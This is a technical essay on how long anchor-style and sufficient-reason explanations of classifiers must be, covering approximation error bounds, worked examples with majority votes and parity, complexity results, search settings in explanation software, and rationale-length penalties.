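When all weights are equal and no word repeats, the random part of the score is the number of heads in n fair coin flips, where n is the number of free words. The error of the normal approximation to this count is below 0.4097/√n. He and Cheng (2026), in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True*, cite Schulz's proof that the constant 0.4097 holds at every n when each term can take only two values. They extend it to every distribution once the number of terms is extremely large.

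The limit of half can exclude an anchor for which the formula works well and admit one for which it may work badly. Suppose an anchor keeps 600 words of a 1,000-word article. Proposition 6 does not cover it, because it uses 60% of the text, but it leaves 400 words free and the error is below 0.021. Proposition 6 does cover an anchor that keeps 4 words of an 11-word review, or 36% of the text, but that leaves seven words free, and the error is only guaranteed to be below 0.155. The error can be almost that large, because seven coin flips give exactly three heads with probability 35/128, or 0.27. The true distribution therefore jumps by 0.27 there, and a smooth curve must miss it by at least 0.13 on one side of the jump.

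The approximation is more reliable with equal weights. With unequal weights, it can fail for a very short anchor in a very long document. In the earlier model, one of the 1,000 features weighs 1,000 times as much as each of the others. If each feature is a word and the anchor is one of the lighter words, a share of 0.001, the output is positive almost exactly when the heavy word is kept, so the precision is 0.5. The normal formula gives about 0.31 because it uses a smooth curve, although the heavy word is either kept or removed. Proposition 6 still holds, but the ratio of weights makes its bound a billion times larger.

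### How little the bound guarantees

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a bound above 1 on their difference gives no information. With equal weights and equal counts, the bound in Proposition 6 is 7.15/√d, which is above 1 until a document has 52 distinct words. For a restaurant review of average length, 11 words, it is about 2.2 even if no word repeats. At 100 distinct words it is 0.715. In the example of the 70-word rule, the formula puts the precision of a 50-word anchor at 0.94, but a bound of 0.715 would only guarantee that the precision is at least about 0.22.

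An error of 0.05 is large for this purpose, since it equals the distance between the precision threshold and certainty. The bound falls below 0.05 only with more than about 20,000 distinct words. To draw conclusions about which anchor the search will select, Lopardo and colleagues rely on a stability result, their Proposition 2, which requires an error of less than a quarter of 0.05. The bound meets that requirement only with about 327,000 distinct words or more.

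Realistic weights make the bound much weaker. The paper gives 1 to 10 as the typical range for rarities and word counts. If the weights w_j differ by a factor of ten and so do the counts, the two ratios multiply the bound by about 32,000, and it stays above 1 until the document has some 50 billion distinct words. The theorem does not apply if the classifier ignores even one word in the document, as it did with "indie", because the smallest weight is then zero.

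The approximation may still be good, since a worst-case bound can be far larger than the usual error. The theorem shows that, under its conditions, the error vanishes as documents grow. But for reviews of the length in these datasets, it guarantees almost nothing, whether an explanation uses more or less than half of the document. Reasons to trust the formula for these reviews therefore have to come from elsewhere.

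### The simulations

Lopardo and colleagues look for those reasons in Appendix C.4. They made up documents of several sizes, with arbitrary word counts between 1 and 10 and weights w_j drawn from a normal distribution. For anchors of several lengths, they simulated 100,000 copies and compared the distribution of the score with the normal curve. They report a much better fit than Proposition 6 predicts, even with few distinct words.

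This supports the formula better than the theorem does, and it comes from conditions where the theorem is useless. Some weights drawn from a normal distribution are very close to zero, so among 100 of them, the largest is typically a few hundred times the smallest in size. The theorem's bound grows with the cube of that ratio, so it would be in the millions.

The right-hand column of plots shows anchors longer than half the document, for which the approximation "may be inaccurate" according to the caption. The appendix's conclusion from the plots is that anchors have to be small relative to the document, and the remark that longer ones are not interpretable comes immediately after.

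The plots don't show whether a poor fit is due to the anchor's share of the document or to the number of free words, because in any one document a longer anchor raises the share and leaves fewer free words. Telling the two apart requires comparing documents of different lengths, and across such documents the coin-flip calculation suggests that the number of free words is responsible. A test could compare, for example, 60% anchors in documents of 50 words and of 5,000. The fit in the longer documents should be good unless a few heavy words dominate.

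The simulations also cannot support the claim that the method rarely returns long anchors. Their documents are lists of made-up numbers, and they test how well a curve fits for anchors of given sizes, not how often a search on real reviews would choose those sizes.

### Normalised counts

Many programs, including the library scikit-learn by default, rescale each document's TF-IDF numbers so that their squares add up to 1. Deleting one word then slightly changes the contribution of all the others, so the terms of the score are no longer independent. The proof of Proposition 9 handles this by showing that the rescaling factor is nearly constant across the copies of a long document, which lets it use Proposition 6. The limit of half comes from Proposition 6, and the proof adds no new reason for it.

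Proposition 9 adds a stricter condition without a comparable defence. Every distinct word must occur at least once outside the anchor, so a word that appears only once in a document cannot be in the anchor. In the restaurant reviews, most words appear only once. The anchor {great, not, bad, fine}, which Lopardo and colleagues use to introduce the method, breaks this condition because each of its words occurs once in the review. The proof does not cover this anchor, but that does not make it uninterpretable, and the same is true of an anchor that uses 51% of a document.

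### What this means for readers

The theorem uses only weights, word counts and coin flips, and none of these depends on a reader. If someone replaced every word with a meaningless code number, the theorem would still hold. Anchors would be unreadable at any length, but their precision and the error bound would stay the same.

The approximation can also fail when nothing is wrong with the anchor. The released software does not use the formula, and its sampling works equally well for long anchors. When very few words are free, a program can check every pattern of replacement instead of approximating. With no free words, L(A) requires division by zero, yet the precision is exactly 1.

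Still, the authors had an understandable reason to discuss long anchors here. Their stability result requires a good approximation for every candidate anchor, and Proposition 6 excludes anchors longer than half the document. This gap does no harm if such anchors never come up, so the factual claim would have been enough to defend the condition. The claim about interpretability is a second defence, stronger than the proof requires. With a limit of 90% and a constant of 80, they would have had to dismiss only anchors that cover more than 90% of a document. Those are close to the full text, where the argument from triviality is strongest.

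## How much of an input a sufficient explanation must contain

For some models, every sufficient explanation uses at least half of the input. The length of the shortest one depends on the model, the input, how certain the explanation has to be, and how D alters the input.

In symbols, a set S of features is a strict sufficient reason if f(z) = f(x) for every input z that agrees with x on S, and a probabilistic one if

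P(f(z) = f(x)) ≥ τ, where z agrees with x on S and D supplies the other features.

Setting τ to 1 gives strict sufficient reasons again, provided D can produce every possible input. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) calls a strict sufficient reason an "abductive explanation" if removing any of its features would make it insufficient.

An explanation from which no feature can be removed is not always the shortest one. Lopardo and colleagues consider a classifier that outputs "positive" if a review contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". In a review with all three words, {not, bad} is a strict sufficient reason because the two words together guarantee the output and neither does so alone, but {good} is shorter. They prove that an exhaustive search returns {good}, which leaves out half of the model's rule. The length of the shortest explanation reflects the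 easiest way to reach a decision, so a complicated model can have a very short explanation.

### Majority votes and parity

Suppose a model takes eleven yes/no features and outputs the majority value, and all eleven are yes. Fixing any six of them guarantees a yes, but fixing only five does not, because the other six could all be no. A strict sufficient reason therefore needs six of the eleven features, or about 55% of the input.

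Now suppose that under D each free vote is yes or no with equal probability. Fixing five votes leaves six free, and the output changes only if all six are no, which has a probability of 1/64, so the precision is 0.984. Fixing four leaves seven free, and the output changes if at most one of them is yes. That happens in 8 of 128 patterns, so the precision is 0.9375. At the usual threshold of 0.95, the shortest explanation therefore has five votes, a share of 0.45. At 0.99 it has six again, so raising the threshold slightly makes the explanation more than half of the input, even though the model and the input are the same.

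With 101 votes, a strict sufficient reason needs 51, just over half, but 16 are enough for a precision of 0.95 and 21 for 0.99, because the free votes mostly cancel out. If k of n votes are fixed as yes, the lead of yes over no averages k with a standard deviation of √(n − k), so a precision of 0.95 requires k to be about 1.645 × √(n − k). For 1,001 votes that is 51, or 5% of the input, compared with 501 for a strict reason. As the number of votes grows, the share needed for any precision below 1 shrinks towards zero, while the strict share never falls below half.

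Parity, by contrast, requires the whole input. Suppose a model outputs "yes" if an odd number of its features are "yes". If even one feature is free, redrawing it makes both outputs equally likely, so any explanation that omits a feature has a precision of exactly 0.5. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.6 therefore doesn't shorten the explanation, whether there are eleven features or a thousand. Nobody would build a text classifier this way, but two negations that cancel each other in a sentence are a small example of parity.

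### Six required words

A more natural model can also require a long anchor. Lopardo and colleagues' Proposition 5 covers classifiers that output "positive" only if a document contains every word on a fixed list, such as a filter that accepts a legal notice only if it includes certain mandatory terms.

The precision of an anchor for such a classifier is the product of the probabilities that each listed word outside the anchor survives. Listed words in the anchor are always present. A listed word outside it that occurs m times in the document disappears only if the coin flips remove all m occurrences, so it survives with probability 1 − 2^(−m).

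Suppose the list has six words, each of which occurs once in an eleven-word review. Leaving out one of them gives a precision of 1/2, and leaving out two gives 1/4. The shortest anchor at any threshold above 1/2 is therefore all six words. The proposition assumes that the words all occur different numbers of times, but its proof also covers this case.

This anchor uses 55% of the review. It has a precision of 1 and contains exactly the six words in the model's rule. Every other document that the model labels positive also contains those words, so a reader who learned the anchor could predict the model's positive labels perfectly. An anchor that uses more than half of a document can therefore be highly informative, at least for one simple kind of model.

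Models that follow different rules can have the same shortest anchor. If a model required all eleven words of the review, its shortest anchor would be the whole review. The same would be true of a model that checked whether an odd number of the eleven were present. Deleting two words would make the first model output "negative" but leave the second model's output unchanged. To tell the models apart, a reader needs to know what happens to the output when words are deleted from the anchor.

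The rule for altering a text can also affect how many words a sufficient explanation must contain. Suppose that a classifier looks for eleven particular words and outputs "positive" if a review contains at least six of them, and that a review contains exactly six. If D redraws the presence of each free word with equal odds, an anchor of five words is enough at 0.95, just as with the votes. If D instead replaces words with the placeholder UNK, it can remove words but cannot add any of the five missing ones. Losing any one of the six then changes the label, so the anchor must contain all six.

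### When required words drop out

Repeating a word can remove it from the anchor without changing the model. At a threshold of 0.95, a required word that occurs four times has to be in the anchor, because the probability that at least one copy survives is only 0.9375. If the word occurs five times, the probability rises to 0.969 and the word can be left out. At a threshold of 0.99, it can be left out once it occurs seven times.

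Lopardo and colleagues checked this with the released software, using a model that labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". They ran the software 100 times on each of two reviews. The anchor usually included "very" when the word occurred four times in the review, but was usually just {good} when it occurred five times. The shorter anchor is half as long and tells the reader less. Someone who relied on it would expect a positive label for any review containing "good", and would be wrong about every one that lacked "very".

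The effect can be much larger. If each of the six required words occurs seven times in a longer document, a single one of them has a precision of 0.96 and passes as an anchor. The original six-word anchor stated the rule, and this one mentions a sixth of it. (The formula printed in Proposition 5 for the number of words that remain cannot be right, since its first factor is 1/2 and the product never reaches 0.95. The proof uses the actual word counts.)

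Testing anchors one altered copy at a time is weak here because D almost never produces a copy without "very". The precision therefore hardly reflects what the model would do with such a copy, even though other people's reviews often lack the word.

### Measured sizes

The constructed examples so far show that long explanations can be necessary. Measurements on trained models give some idea of how long explanations must be in practice to meet the strict guarantee.

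Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, describe size as arguably the most visible drawback of strict explanations. They illustrate the probabilistic alternative with a small decision tree over three features, two with four possible values and one with two. For their example input, a strict sufficient reason needs two of the three features. Fixing only the two-valued feature leaves 16 possible inputs, and the tree gives the same output for 15 of them, a precision of 0.9375. At their threshold of 0.93, that one feature, a third of the input, is therefore enough. At a threshold of 0.95, the explanation would again need two-thirds of the input.

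In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) compared strict and probabilistic explanations on Adult, a standard table of census data for predicting income. They reduced the table to eleven features so that they could find the shortest strict sufficient reasons by brute force. These reasons contained 4.3 features on average, or 39% of the input. Probabilistic explanations with two features, or 18% of the input, had an average precision of 0.95.

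Since this table happens to have as many features as the first majority vote, the figures can stand side by side:

| Features fixed | Parity | Majority vote | Adult, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.98 | – |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1 | – |

The trained model bases its decisions on fewer features than a majority vote does, but the averages don't show how much people vary. The precision at two features has a standard deviation of 0.08, so for some people two features fall well short of 0.95. The length of a strict explanation has a standard deviation of 1.13, so six features is about one and a half standard deviations above the average. Some people may well have needed more than half of their features for a strict explanation.

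Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish handwritten threes from fives in MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. Ten pixels (1.3% of the image) gave an average precision of 0.99 over 50 test images, and twenty (2.6%) gave 1.00 after rounding. The 1.00 is an estimate from samples, so it doesn't show that twenty pixels are a strict sufficient reason. The sizes of strict sufficient reasons aren't available for comparison, because finding them by brute force is infeasible with 784 pixels.

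The pixel counts are so low partly because of how Wang and colleagues generate the free pixels. They first learn a model of what the images look like, then draw the free pixels from it given the fixed ones. A few white pixels at the top of a digit make many of their neighbours likely to be white too, so a few fixed pixels constrain many free ones. The choice of D can also make an explanation too short. Wang and colleagues ran the released anchor software on the same images with a threshold of 0.95, but the anchors' average precision was only 0.66 when measured against realistic images. Their own method reached 0.86 with the same number of pixels. Some of the anchors would have needed more pixels to reach the 0.95 threshold.

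### Linear models

A majority vote is a linear model with equal weights. When the weights are unequal, a strict explanation can be far longer than a probabilistic one. In the 1,000-feature model of Subercaseaux and colleagues, the shortest strict sufficient reasons have 251 members, but the one heavy feature has a precision above 0.999999 by itself. When it is present, the output changes only if fewer than 250 of the other 999 features are present, and on average about 500 are. The other 250 members of the strict explanation serve only to rule out this extremely unlikely case.

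Short explanations are also unusually easy to find for linear models. Subercaseaux and colleagues score each feature by the size of its weight, positive if the feature's value supports the decision and negative if it opposes it. They prove that when D redraws features with equal odds, the best explanation of k features is the k with the highest scores. Finding the shortest explanation therefore only requires finding the smallest k that meets the threshold, without searching through sets of features.

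Even that is difficult to do exactly, because calculating the exact precision is a hard counting problem. Sampling gives a good estimate, but if the precision is very close to the threshold, an estimate can't establish which is higher. Subercaseaux and colleagues propose an algorithm that draws a threshold at random from a narrow range around the one requested, which makes a near-tie unlikely, and then finds k by repeated halving. The result is, with high probability, the shortest possible explanation for the threshold drawn. A bank that must not overstate the precision of its explanations could place the whole range above the precision it advertises. The method is efficient in theory, but they concede that it already takes a lot of computation with 500 features, a range of 0.1 either side and a 1% chance of failure.

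Lopardo and colleagues prove a similar result for text. If precision is replaced by its normal approximation and the classifier's constant term is not too negative, an exhaustive search adds the words with the largest positive weights w_j first. When they ran the released software on logistic models, its anchors matched this prediction less well when the model was more confident. For Yelp reviews, the average overlap (where 1 means identical sets) was 0.35 overall and 0.80 for reviews that the model gave a probability below 0.75 of being positive. When the model is confident, many anchors of the same length pass, and the software returns one of them more or less at random. A short anchor in such a case is sufficient, but its words did not necessarily matter more than others.

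A small change in the threshold can greatly change the length of the explanation. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that for any threshold below 1 and any increase in it, there is a linear model whose explanation must lengthen by a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of features. Consider a model with one heavy feature and 10,000 light ones, which outputs "positive" if the heavy feature and at least half of the light ones are present. If every feature is present, the heavy one alone has a precision just above 0.5. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 means the explanation must also include 25 light features. So accepting a slightly lower precision may sometimes allow a far shorter explanation, but the length at 0.95 alone doesn't show whether it would.

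Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) use linear models as explanations for models of any type. Instead of a set of features, the reader gets a few weights that add up to the model's output. In their example, a bank charges a customer 8% interest, and the explanation is that a low debt ratio takes off 3 points and a short credit history adds 11. The two weights show the direction and size of each feature's effect, which a set of two features cannot. Long explanations can still be necessary. Part of their proof replaces single features with the parity of k + 1 copies, so that an explanation limited to k weights can contain no information about the original features.

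### Finding the shortest explanation

If a program returns an anchor with six of eleven words, either no shorter anchor exists or the program missed one. Telling these apart requires a search guaranteed to find the shortest anchor, and for most models no fast search can guarantee this.

"Fast" here means polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features. An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The two labels in the bottom row of the table mark problems that are probably even harder.

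| Model | Shortest strict reason | Shortest probabilistic reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Fast | Hard exactly, fast if the threshold can move slightly |
| Decision tree | NP-hard | NP-hard at every fixed threshold |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | NP^PP-hard |

The right-hand column combines two difficulties. There are exponentially many sets of features to choose from, and checking one set means counting over exponentially many altered inputs. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) proves that for decision trees, choosing the set is still hard even though the counting is easy.

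They also proved that, for probabilistic sufficient reasons in a decision tree, it is NP-hard even to find one from which no features can be removed. Finding such a strict sufficient reason is easy, by starting from the whole input and dropping features one at a time until none can go. The probabilistic case is harder because fixing more features can lower the precision. Their example amounts to a model with three features that outputs "yes" unless exactly two of them are present. If all three are present, fixing none has a precision of 5/8, while fixing any one or two has a precision of 1/2.

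The same pattern with eight features shows how badly the simple method can fail at the usual threshold. The model outputs "yes" unless exactly seven features are present, and the input has all eight. Dropping any one feature lowers the precision to 1/2, so the method stops at once and returns the entire input. But the model outputs "yes" for 248 of the 256 possible inputs, so an explanation with no features has a precision of 0.97, and the share of 1 is due entirely to the search.

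This problem does not arise in models where adding a feature can never turn a "yes" into a "no". Arenas and colleagues show that for such decision trees, an explanation with no unnecessary features is easy to find. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that dropping features one at a time always works for linear models, and Izza and colleagues found that it usually worked in their experiments on several other types of classifier.

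Accepting an explanation that is only nearly the shortest doesn't make the search much easier in the worst case. Koriche and colleagues cite others' results showing that, for decision trees and neural networks with d features, it is NP-hard to guarantee an explanation within a factor of d^(1−α) of the shortest, for any α above zero. The whole input is at most d times as long as the shortest non-empty explanation, so the best guarantee a fast algorithm can give is barely better than returning the entire text. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that, for neural networks and ensembles of trees, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP. This holds even when the distribution comes from a dataset with a single example.

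Bassan and colleagues also show that the problem becomes easier when the explanation covers the model's average behaviour over all inputs. Fixing more features can never lower that average precision, so dropping features one at a time works. But such an explanation identifies the features the model generally relies on and doesn't explain why it labelled one particular review positive.

These results are about the worst case. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) argues that researchers too readily treat NP-hard problems as unsolvable, when modern solvers routinely handle logical formulas with millions of variables. Arenas and colleagues used such solvers to find probabilistic explanations for decision trees of practical size. There is less reason for optimism about neural networks, since Izza and colleagues expect NP^PP problems to remain too hard for current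 solvers.

Koriche and colleagues point out that the released anchor software also has no limit on how long its anchors may be relative to the shortest. A short anchor proves that a short explanation exists, if its precision is as high as estimated, but the software may return a long anchor even when a shorter one would be sufficient. Counts of long anchors on real data can therefore overstate how often long explanations are necessary.

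For very short texts, a program can calculate the exact precision of every possible anchor. When the software replaces words with UNK, an eleven-word review has only 2^11, or 2,048, possible altered copies, so the program can run the classifier on all of them and determine whether six words were necessary. A twenty-word review takes about a million runs, which is still feasible for a small classifier. A Yelp review of average length, 133 words, would take about 10^40 runs, which is far too many.

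## How limits on explanation length are chosen

Nobody can test every set of words in a 133-word review, so Ribeiro and colleagues' search builds an anchor one word at a time and stops when the precision is high enough. The search has no limit on length, but its settings and the choice of what counts as one feature both affect how long the anchors are.

### The anchor search

1. Start from the empty rule, which holds no words fixed.
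2. Make new candidates by adding one more word to each rule kept so far, in every possible way. An eleven-word review gives eleven candidates in the first round.
3. Estimate each candidate's precision by running the model on altered copies, and keep the best B candidates.
4. If any of these meets the precision threshold, it is an anchor. Remember the anchor with the greatest coverage.
5. Go back to step 2, but drop every new candidate whose coverage is no greater than that of the best anchor found. Stop when no candidates are left.

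Under the coin-flipping rule, each added word halves coverage, so step 5 ends a search on text once it has found an anchor. In a table, a longer anchor can have higher coverage because some conditions fit far more people than others. If a rare occupation is an anchor by itself but fits 1% of people, and three common conditions together are an anchor that fits 30%, the search selects the longer one.

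Step 3 would be slow if every candidate got the same number of samples, so the search uses KL-LUCB. This method keeps lower and upper confidence limits on each candidate's precision and samples mainly where the ranking is uncertain. To find the best candidate, it compares the current leader with the rival that has the highest upper limit, and stops when that limit is at most ε above the leader's lower limit. The chosen candidate's precision is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ.

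Ribeiro and colleagues left the effect of B, ε and δ to future work. Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text*, the reference page for its text explainer, lists quite different defaults. (It calls the tolerance "tau", which is easy to confuse with the threshold τ.)

| Setting | Ribeiro and colleagues | Seldon, for text |
|---|---|---|
| Precision threshold | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Candidates kept, B | 10 | 1 |
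| Tolerance, ε | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Accepted chance of error, δ | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Stops at the first anchor found | no | yes |
| Longest anchor allowed | no limit | no limit |

Anchors can be longer when B, the number of candidates the search keeps after each round, is small. Suppose a model labels a seven-word review positive if it contains words 1 and 2, or if it contains word 3 and at least two of words 4 to 7. The shortest anchor is words 1 and 2. But word 3 alone has a precision of 0.77 and word 1 only 0.67, so a search with B = 1 starts with word 3 and ends with a three-word anchor. With B = 10, the search keeps all seven single words after the first round and finds the anchor of words 1 and 2 in the second.

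A large tolerance ε can do more harm by letting unnecessary words into an anchor. The earlier classifier requires six of the words in an eleven-word review. Fixing one required word raises the precision from 1/64 to 1/32, and fixing an irrelevant word leaves it at 1/64. That difference is far below an ε of 0.1, so a search that keeps one candidate can start with an irrelevant word without breaking its guarantee. With very bad luck, it could add all five irrelevant words first and return the whole review. One or two unnecessary words would not be surprising. An anchor that uses more than half of a document may therefore be that long partly because of the tolerance.

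A smaller δ widens the confidence limits, so the software needs more samples before it accepts an anchor and is less likely to accept one that is too short. Implementations also differ in how strictly they apply the threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues require the lower confidence limit to be above 0.95. Seldon's code requires the estimate to be at least 0.95 but lets the lower limit fall short by a margin, which is 0.05 by default according to Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_base*. With the text defaults, an estimate of exactly 0.95 passes after about 140 copies. A set of words whose true precision is slightly too low can therefore pass, making the anchor too short.

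The software can also reject a set that meets the threshold. When a candidate's estimated precision is below the threshold, the software takes more samples only if the upper limit is at least the threshold plus the margin. This rule is in Snyk's *alibi.explainers.anchor.anchor base.AnchorBaseBeam*, which reproduces an early version of Seldon's code. With a threshold of 0.95 and a margin of 0.05, the sum is 1, which the upper limit can't reach once a single copy has changed the label, so the software rejects the candidate at once. When the software tests a set with a true precision of 0.96 on 100 copies, the estimate is below 0.95 about one time in five, and the search then goes on to longer sets.

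Recent work on language models has tried to make the search faster without limiting length. According to *MAnchors*, a 2026 manuscript, explaining one input can take several hours in some settings, most of it spent on sampling. Its method stores short, imprecise rules from earlier inputs. For a new text, it takes the rule of a similar stored input, replaces each word in the rule with the closest word in the new text, and adds words until the precision is high enough. On the language model Llama 3 (8B), this was 8.74 times as fast as the original search and used 87% fewer samples. But the method never removes words from a borrowed rule, so any irrelevant word stays in the anchor. The algorithm as printed also adds a word before it first checks the precision, so a one-word borrowed rule always grows to at least two words.

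### Caps in the software

Users of Seldon's software can cap the length of an explanation with an option called max_anchor_size. The default is "None", which the code replaces with the number of features in the input, so there is no cap unless the user sets one. The option takes a number of features rather than a share, so someone who wanted to limit explanations to half of a document would have to work out a new number for every document.

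Ribeiro and colleagues' paper doesn't mention a cap, but the original package probably has one. Seldon's documentation says its software builds on the first author's published code, and the early version on Snyk already includes the same option with the same default.

If the search reaches the cap without finding an anchor, the software still returns a set of words. Seldon's code compares the best candidates of every length and returns the one with the highest estimated precision, which is usually close to the cap in length because longer sets tend to have higher precision. It also logs a warning and marks the result as unsuccessful. The reference page for the text explainer says that the software returns the candidate with the highest coverage, not the highest precision, which for text would usually be a single word. The early version printed its warning only for users who had asked for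 progress reports, and it did not mark the result as a failure. A user who didn't check the precision could easily have mistaken the result of a failed search for an anchor.

In the example with six required words, a limit of half the review would cut just one word from the explanation, and a reader who relied on the shortened explanation would be wrong about half of the altered copies.

A search can also fail when there is no cap on length. The whole of a text is always an anchor, but a full row of a table may not be if the software has sorted numbers into ranges. An anchor that includes "age between 28 and 37" still lets the age vary within that range, so if the model's decision changes at 30, fixing every attribute to its range may not be enough. Seldon mentions this cause in its warning and suggests narrower ranges.

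### What counts as one feature

Before a user can limit an anchor to a share of an image, someone has to choose how many pieces to divide the image into. In one example in Seldon's documentation, a segmentation program is set to request 15 superpixels. Another example divides the image into rectangles of 4 by 7 pixels, which makes 1,792 rectangles in a 224 by 224 pixel image. A limit of half would allow seven superpixels or 896 rectangles.

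The way a picture is divided can change the area an explanation covers, as well as the number of patches in it. Suppose a model recognises a dog from its face, which fills a quarter of the picture but straddles two of four large patches. The anchor must include both patches, a share of 0.5. With a hundred small patches, it might need about thirty. Superpixels also vary in size, so eight out of fifteen can cover most of a picture, or only a small part of it if the segmentation has split a detailed face into many pieces and left the sky as one.

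In tables, dividing the values into finer ranges normally leaves the number of attributes in the table unchanged but makes each condition stricter. Seldon's *anchor tabular* gives the default cut points as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which divide the values into four ranges. With ten ranges, a condition on age would narrow down someone's age further, so an anchor may need fewer attributes. If attributes were independent, an anchor with three conditions would fit 1 person in 64 with four ranges per attribute, and an anchor with two conditions would fit 1 in 100 with ten. In a table of twelve attributes, the first anchor uses 25% of the attributes and the second uses 17%, even though the second applies to fewer people.

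*Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (2024) adapts anchors to continuous features and searches for the box, or combination of ranges, with the greatest coverage. Counting features is even less informative for such a box, because a range that excludes one person in a thousand would count as much as one that excludes nearly everyone. An explanation could therefore use every attribute and still be very general.

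Some methods select whole sentences rather than words, the seemingly natural unit of text. For these methods, half of a three-sentence review is either one sentence or two, depending on how the designer rounds.

### Models trained to select a rationale

A rationale is a part of a text that a model or a person selects as the grounds for a label. Some models select a rationale as part of making the prediction. One component, the identifier, reads the whole text and selects some of the words. A second, the classifier, sees only those words and predicts the label. The designer trains both together to minimise

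prediction error + λ × penalty,

where the penalty discourages unwanted selections and λ sets how much it matters.

When a classifier sees only the explanation, a limit on the explanation's length changes the model itself, unlike a limit on the length of an anchor, which explains a model that already exists. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, cite one earlier model that used less than half of each text and was 84.0% accurate, compared with 91.0% with the full text. They describe three kinds of penalty from earlier work and add a fourth.

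The simplest penalty is the number of words selected, multiplied by a weight λ. It sets no target length, so the designer controls length only indirectly, by changing λ. If a twenty-first word reduces the prediction error by more than λ, including it lowers the total loss.

Another penalty applies only above a target share α:

max(0, (words selected)/n − α),

where n is the number of words in the text. (Shen and colleagues describe it in one place as a penalty on rationales shorter than the target, but their formula penalises longer ones.) Anything up to the target is free, so the model has no reason to leave out a word that helps even slightly. Above the target it pays for each extra word, but it can still go over if the prediction improves enough.

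A third approach, the information bottleneck, starts from a prior, which is a fixed assumption about how likely each word is to be in the rationale before anyone has looked at the text. The penalty measures how far the identifier's probabilities depart from it. If the prior gives every word the same chance π, independently of the others, and the identifier selects word i with probability pᵢ, the penalty is

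Σ [pᵢ log(pᵢ/π) + (1 − pᵢ) log((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − π))].

This penalty is zero when every pᵢ equals π. When every pᵢ is instead 0 or 1, so that each word is either certainly left out or certainly selected, π = 0.2 adds 1.61 to the penalty for each selected word and 0.22 for each omitted one. Selecting a word therefore raises the penalty by a fixed 1.39, as a plain length penalty would. With π = 0.5, selected and omitted words both add 0.69, so the penalty puts no limit on length, even though a prior of one half may seem to limit the rationale to half the document.

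Shen and colleagues' own model, LimitedInk, is trained to select exactly k words. The identifier gives each word a value between 0 and 1. The penalty sorts these values from lowest to highest and compares them with a list of n − k zeros followed by k ones. For five words and k = 2, the values 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0 become 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. Their differences from 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 add up to 0.6, and training pushes this total towards zero. A second term adds up the differences between the values of neighbouring words, which gives one continuous phrase a lower penalty than the same number of scattered words.

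The penalties below are for a 100-word text and a target of 20%, before multiplying by λ. Each row has its own scale, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Penalty | 10 words | 20 words | 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain length | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Above a target share | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Information bottleneck, certain choices | 36 | 50 | 92 |
| Exact length | 10 | 0 | 30 |

Only the exact-length penalty penalizes rationales shorter than the target length. If three words are enough to explain a text and the target is twenty, LimitedInk must still select seventeen more.

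### Where the target comes from

Researchers often set the target share to the average length of the passages that human annotators marked in the same dataset. This makes it easy to compare a model's rationales with people's. But the annotators marked evidence for the correct label, and a model may need more or less text than that to reach its own decision.

Shen and colleagues chose the length that gave the most accurate predictions. They trained LimitedInk to use 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the text, and reported the best length for each of five datasets. It was 50% for three of them, 40% for one and 30% for one. On film reviews, the 50% model scored 0.90 on a combined measure of precision and recall for predicting labels, compared with 0.91 for a model that read the full text. Since 50% was often the best length and they tested nothing longer, these results can't show that half is enough,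 and the obvious next step is to try 60%.

A single share for a whole dataset can also suit some texts badly. In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) use a trained classifier to choose a length for each document. Their method ranks the words by importance with a standard scoring method, then masks the top word, the top two, and so on up to a cap, measuring each time how much the classifier's output probabilities change. The rationale is the set of words whose masking changes the output most.

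The cap on rationale length was 20% of the text for three datasets and 10% for the fourth, to allow comparison with fixed-length rationales. The average length fell from 20% to 16% in two datasets and 15% in a third, and from 10% to 7% in the fourth. Removing these shorter rationales often changed the output at least as much as removing the fixed-length ones, but keeping only the shorter rationales usually preserved the prediction somewhat less well. This matters for a comparison with anchors, because an anchor has to be sufficient for the prediction, while this method selects words whose removal changes the output.

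The averages are close to the caps, so the caps probably still determined the length for many documents. The same percentage also allows very different amounts of text, with 20% giving about four words for a film review sentence of average length in their data and 61 for a reading-comprehension text. For the review "It's just incredibly dull", the fixed 20% rationale was only "incredibly". When they raised the cap to 40%, their method selected "incredibly dull".

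None of these methods bases a limit of one half on evidence about readers. Seldon's software has no default cap, and Chrysostomou and Aletras chose not to run human experiments because they were studying whether rationales are true to the model. Shen and colleagues tested rationales on readers, but only at the same five lengths, so they have no results for rationales longer than half the document.

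## How long anchors turn out in text, tables and images

Counting the anchors that use more than half of a document would test the claim that they hardly ever occur. Lopardo and colleagues published neither that count nor an average anchor length. They do give the average length of the reviews, which is 11 words for restaurant reviews and 133 for Yelp.

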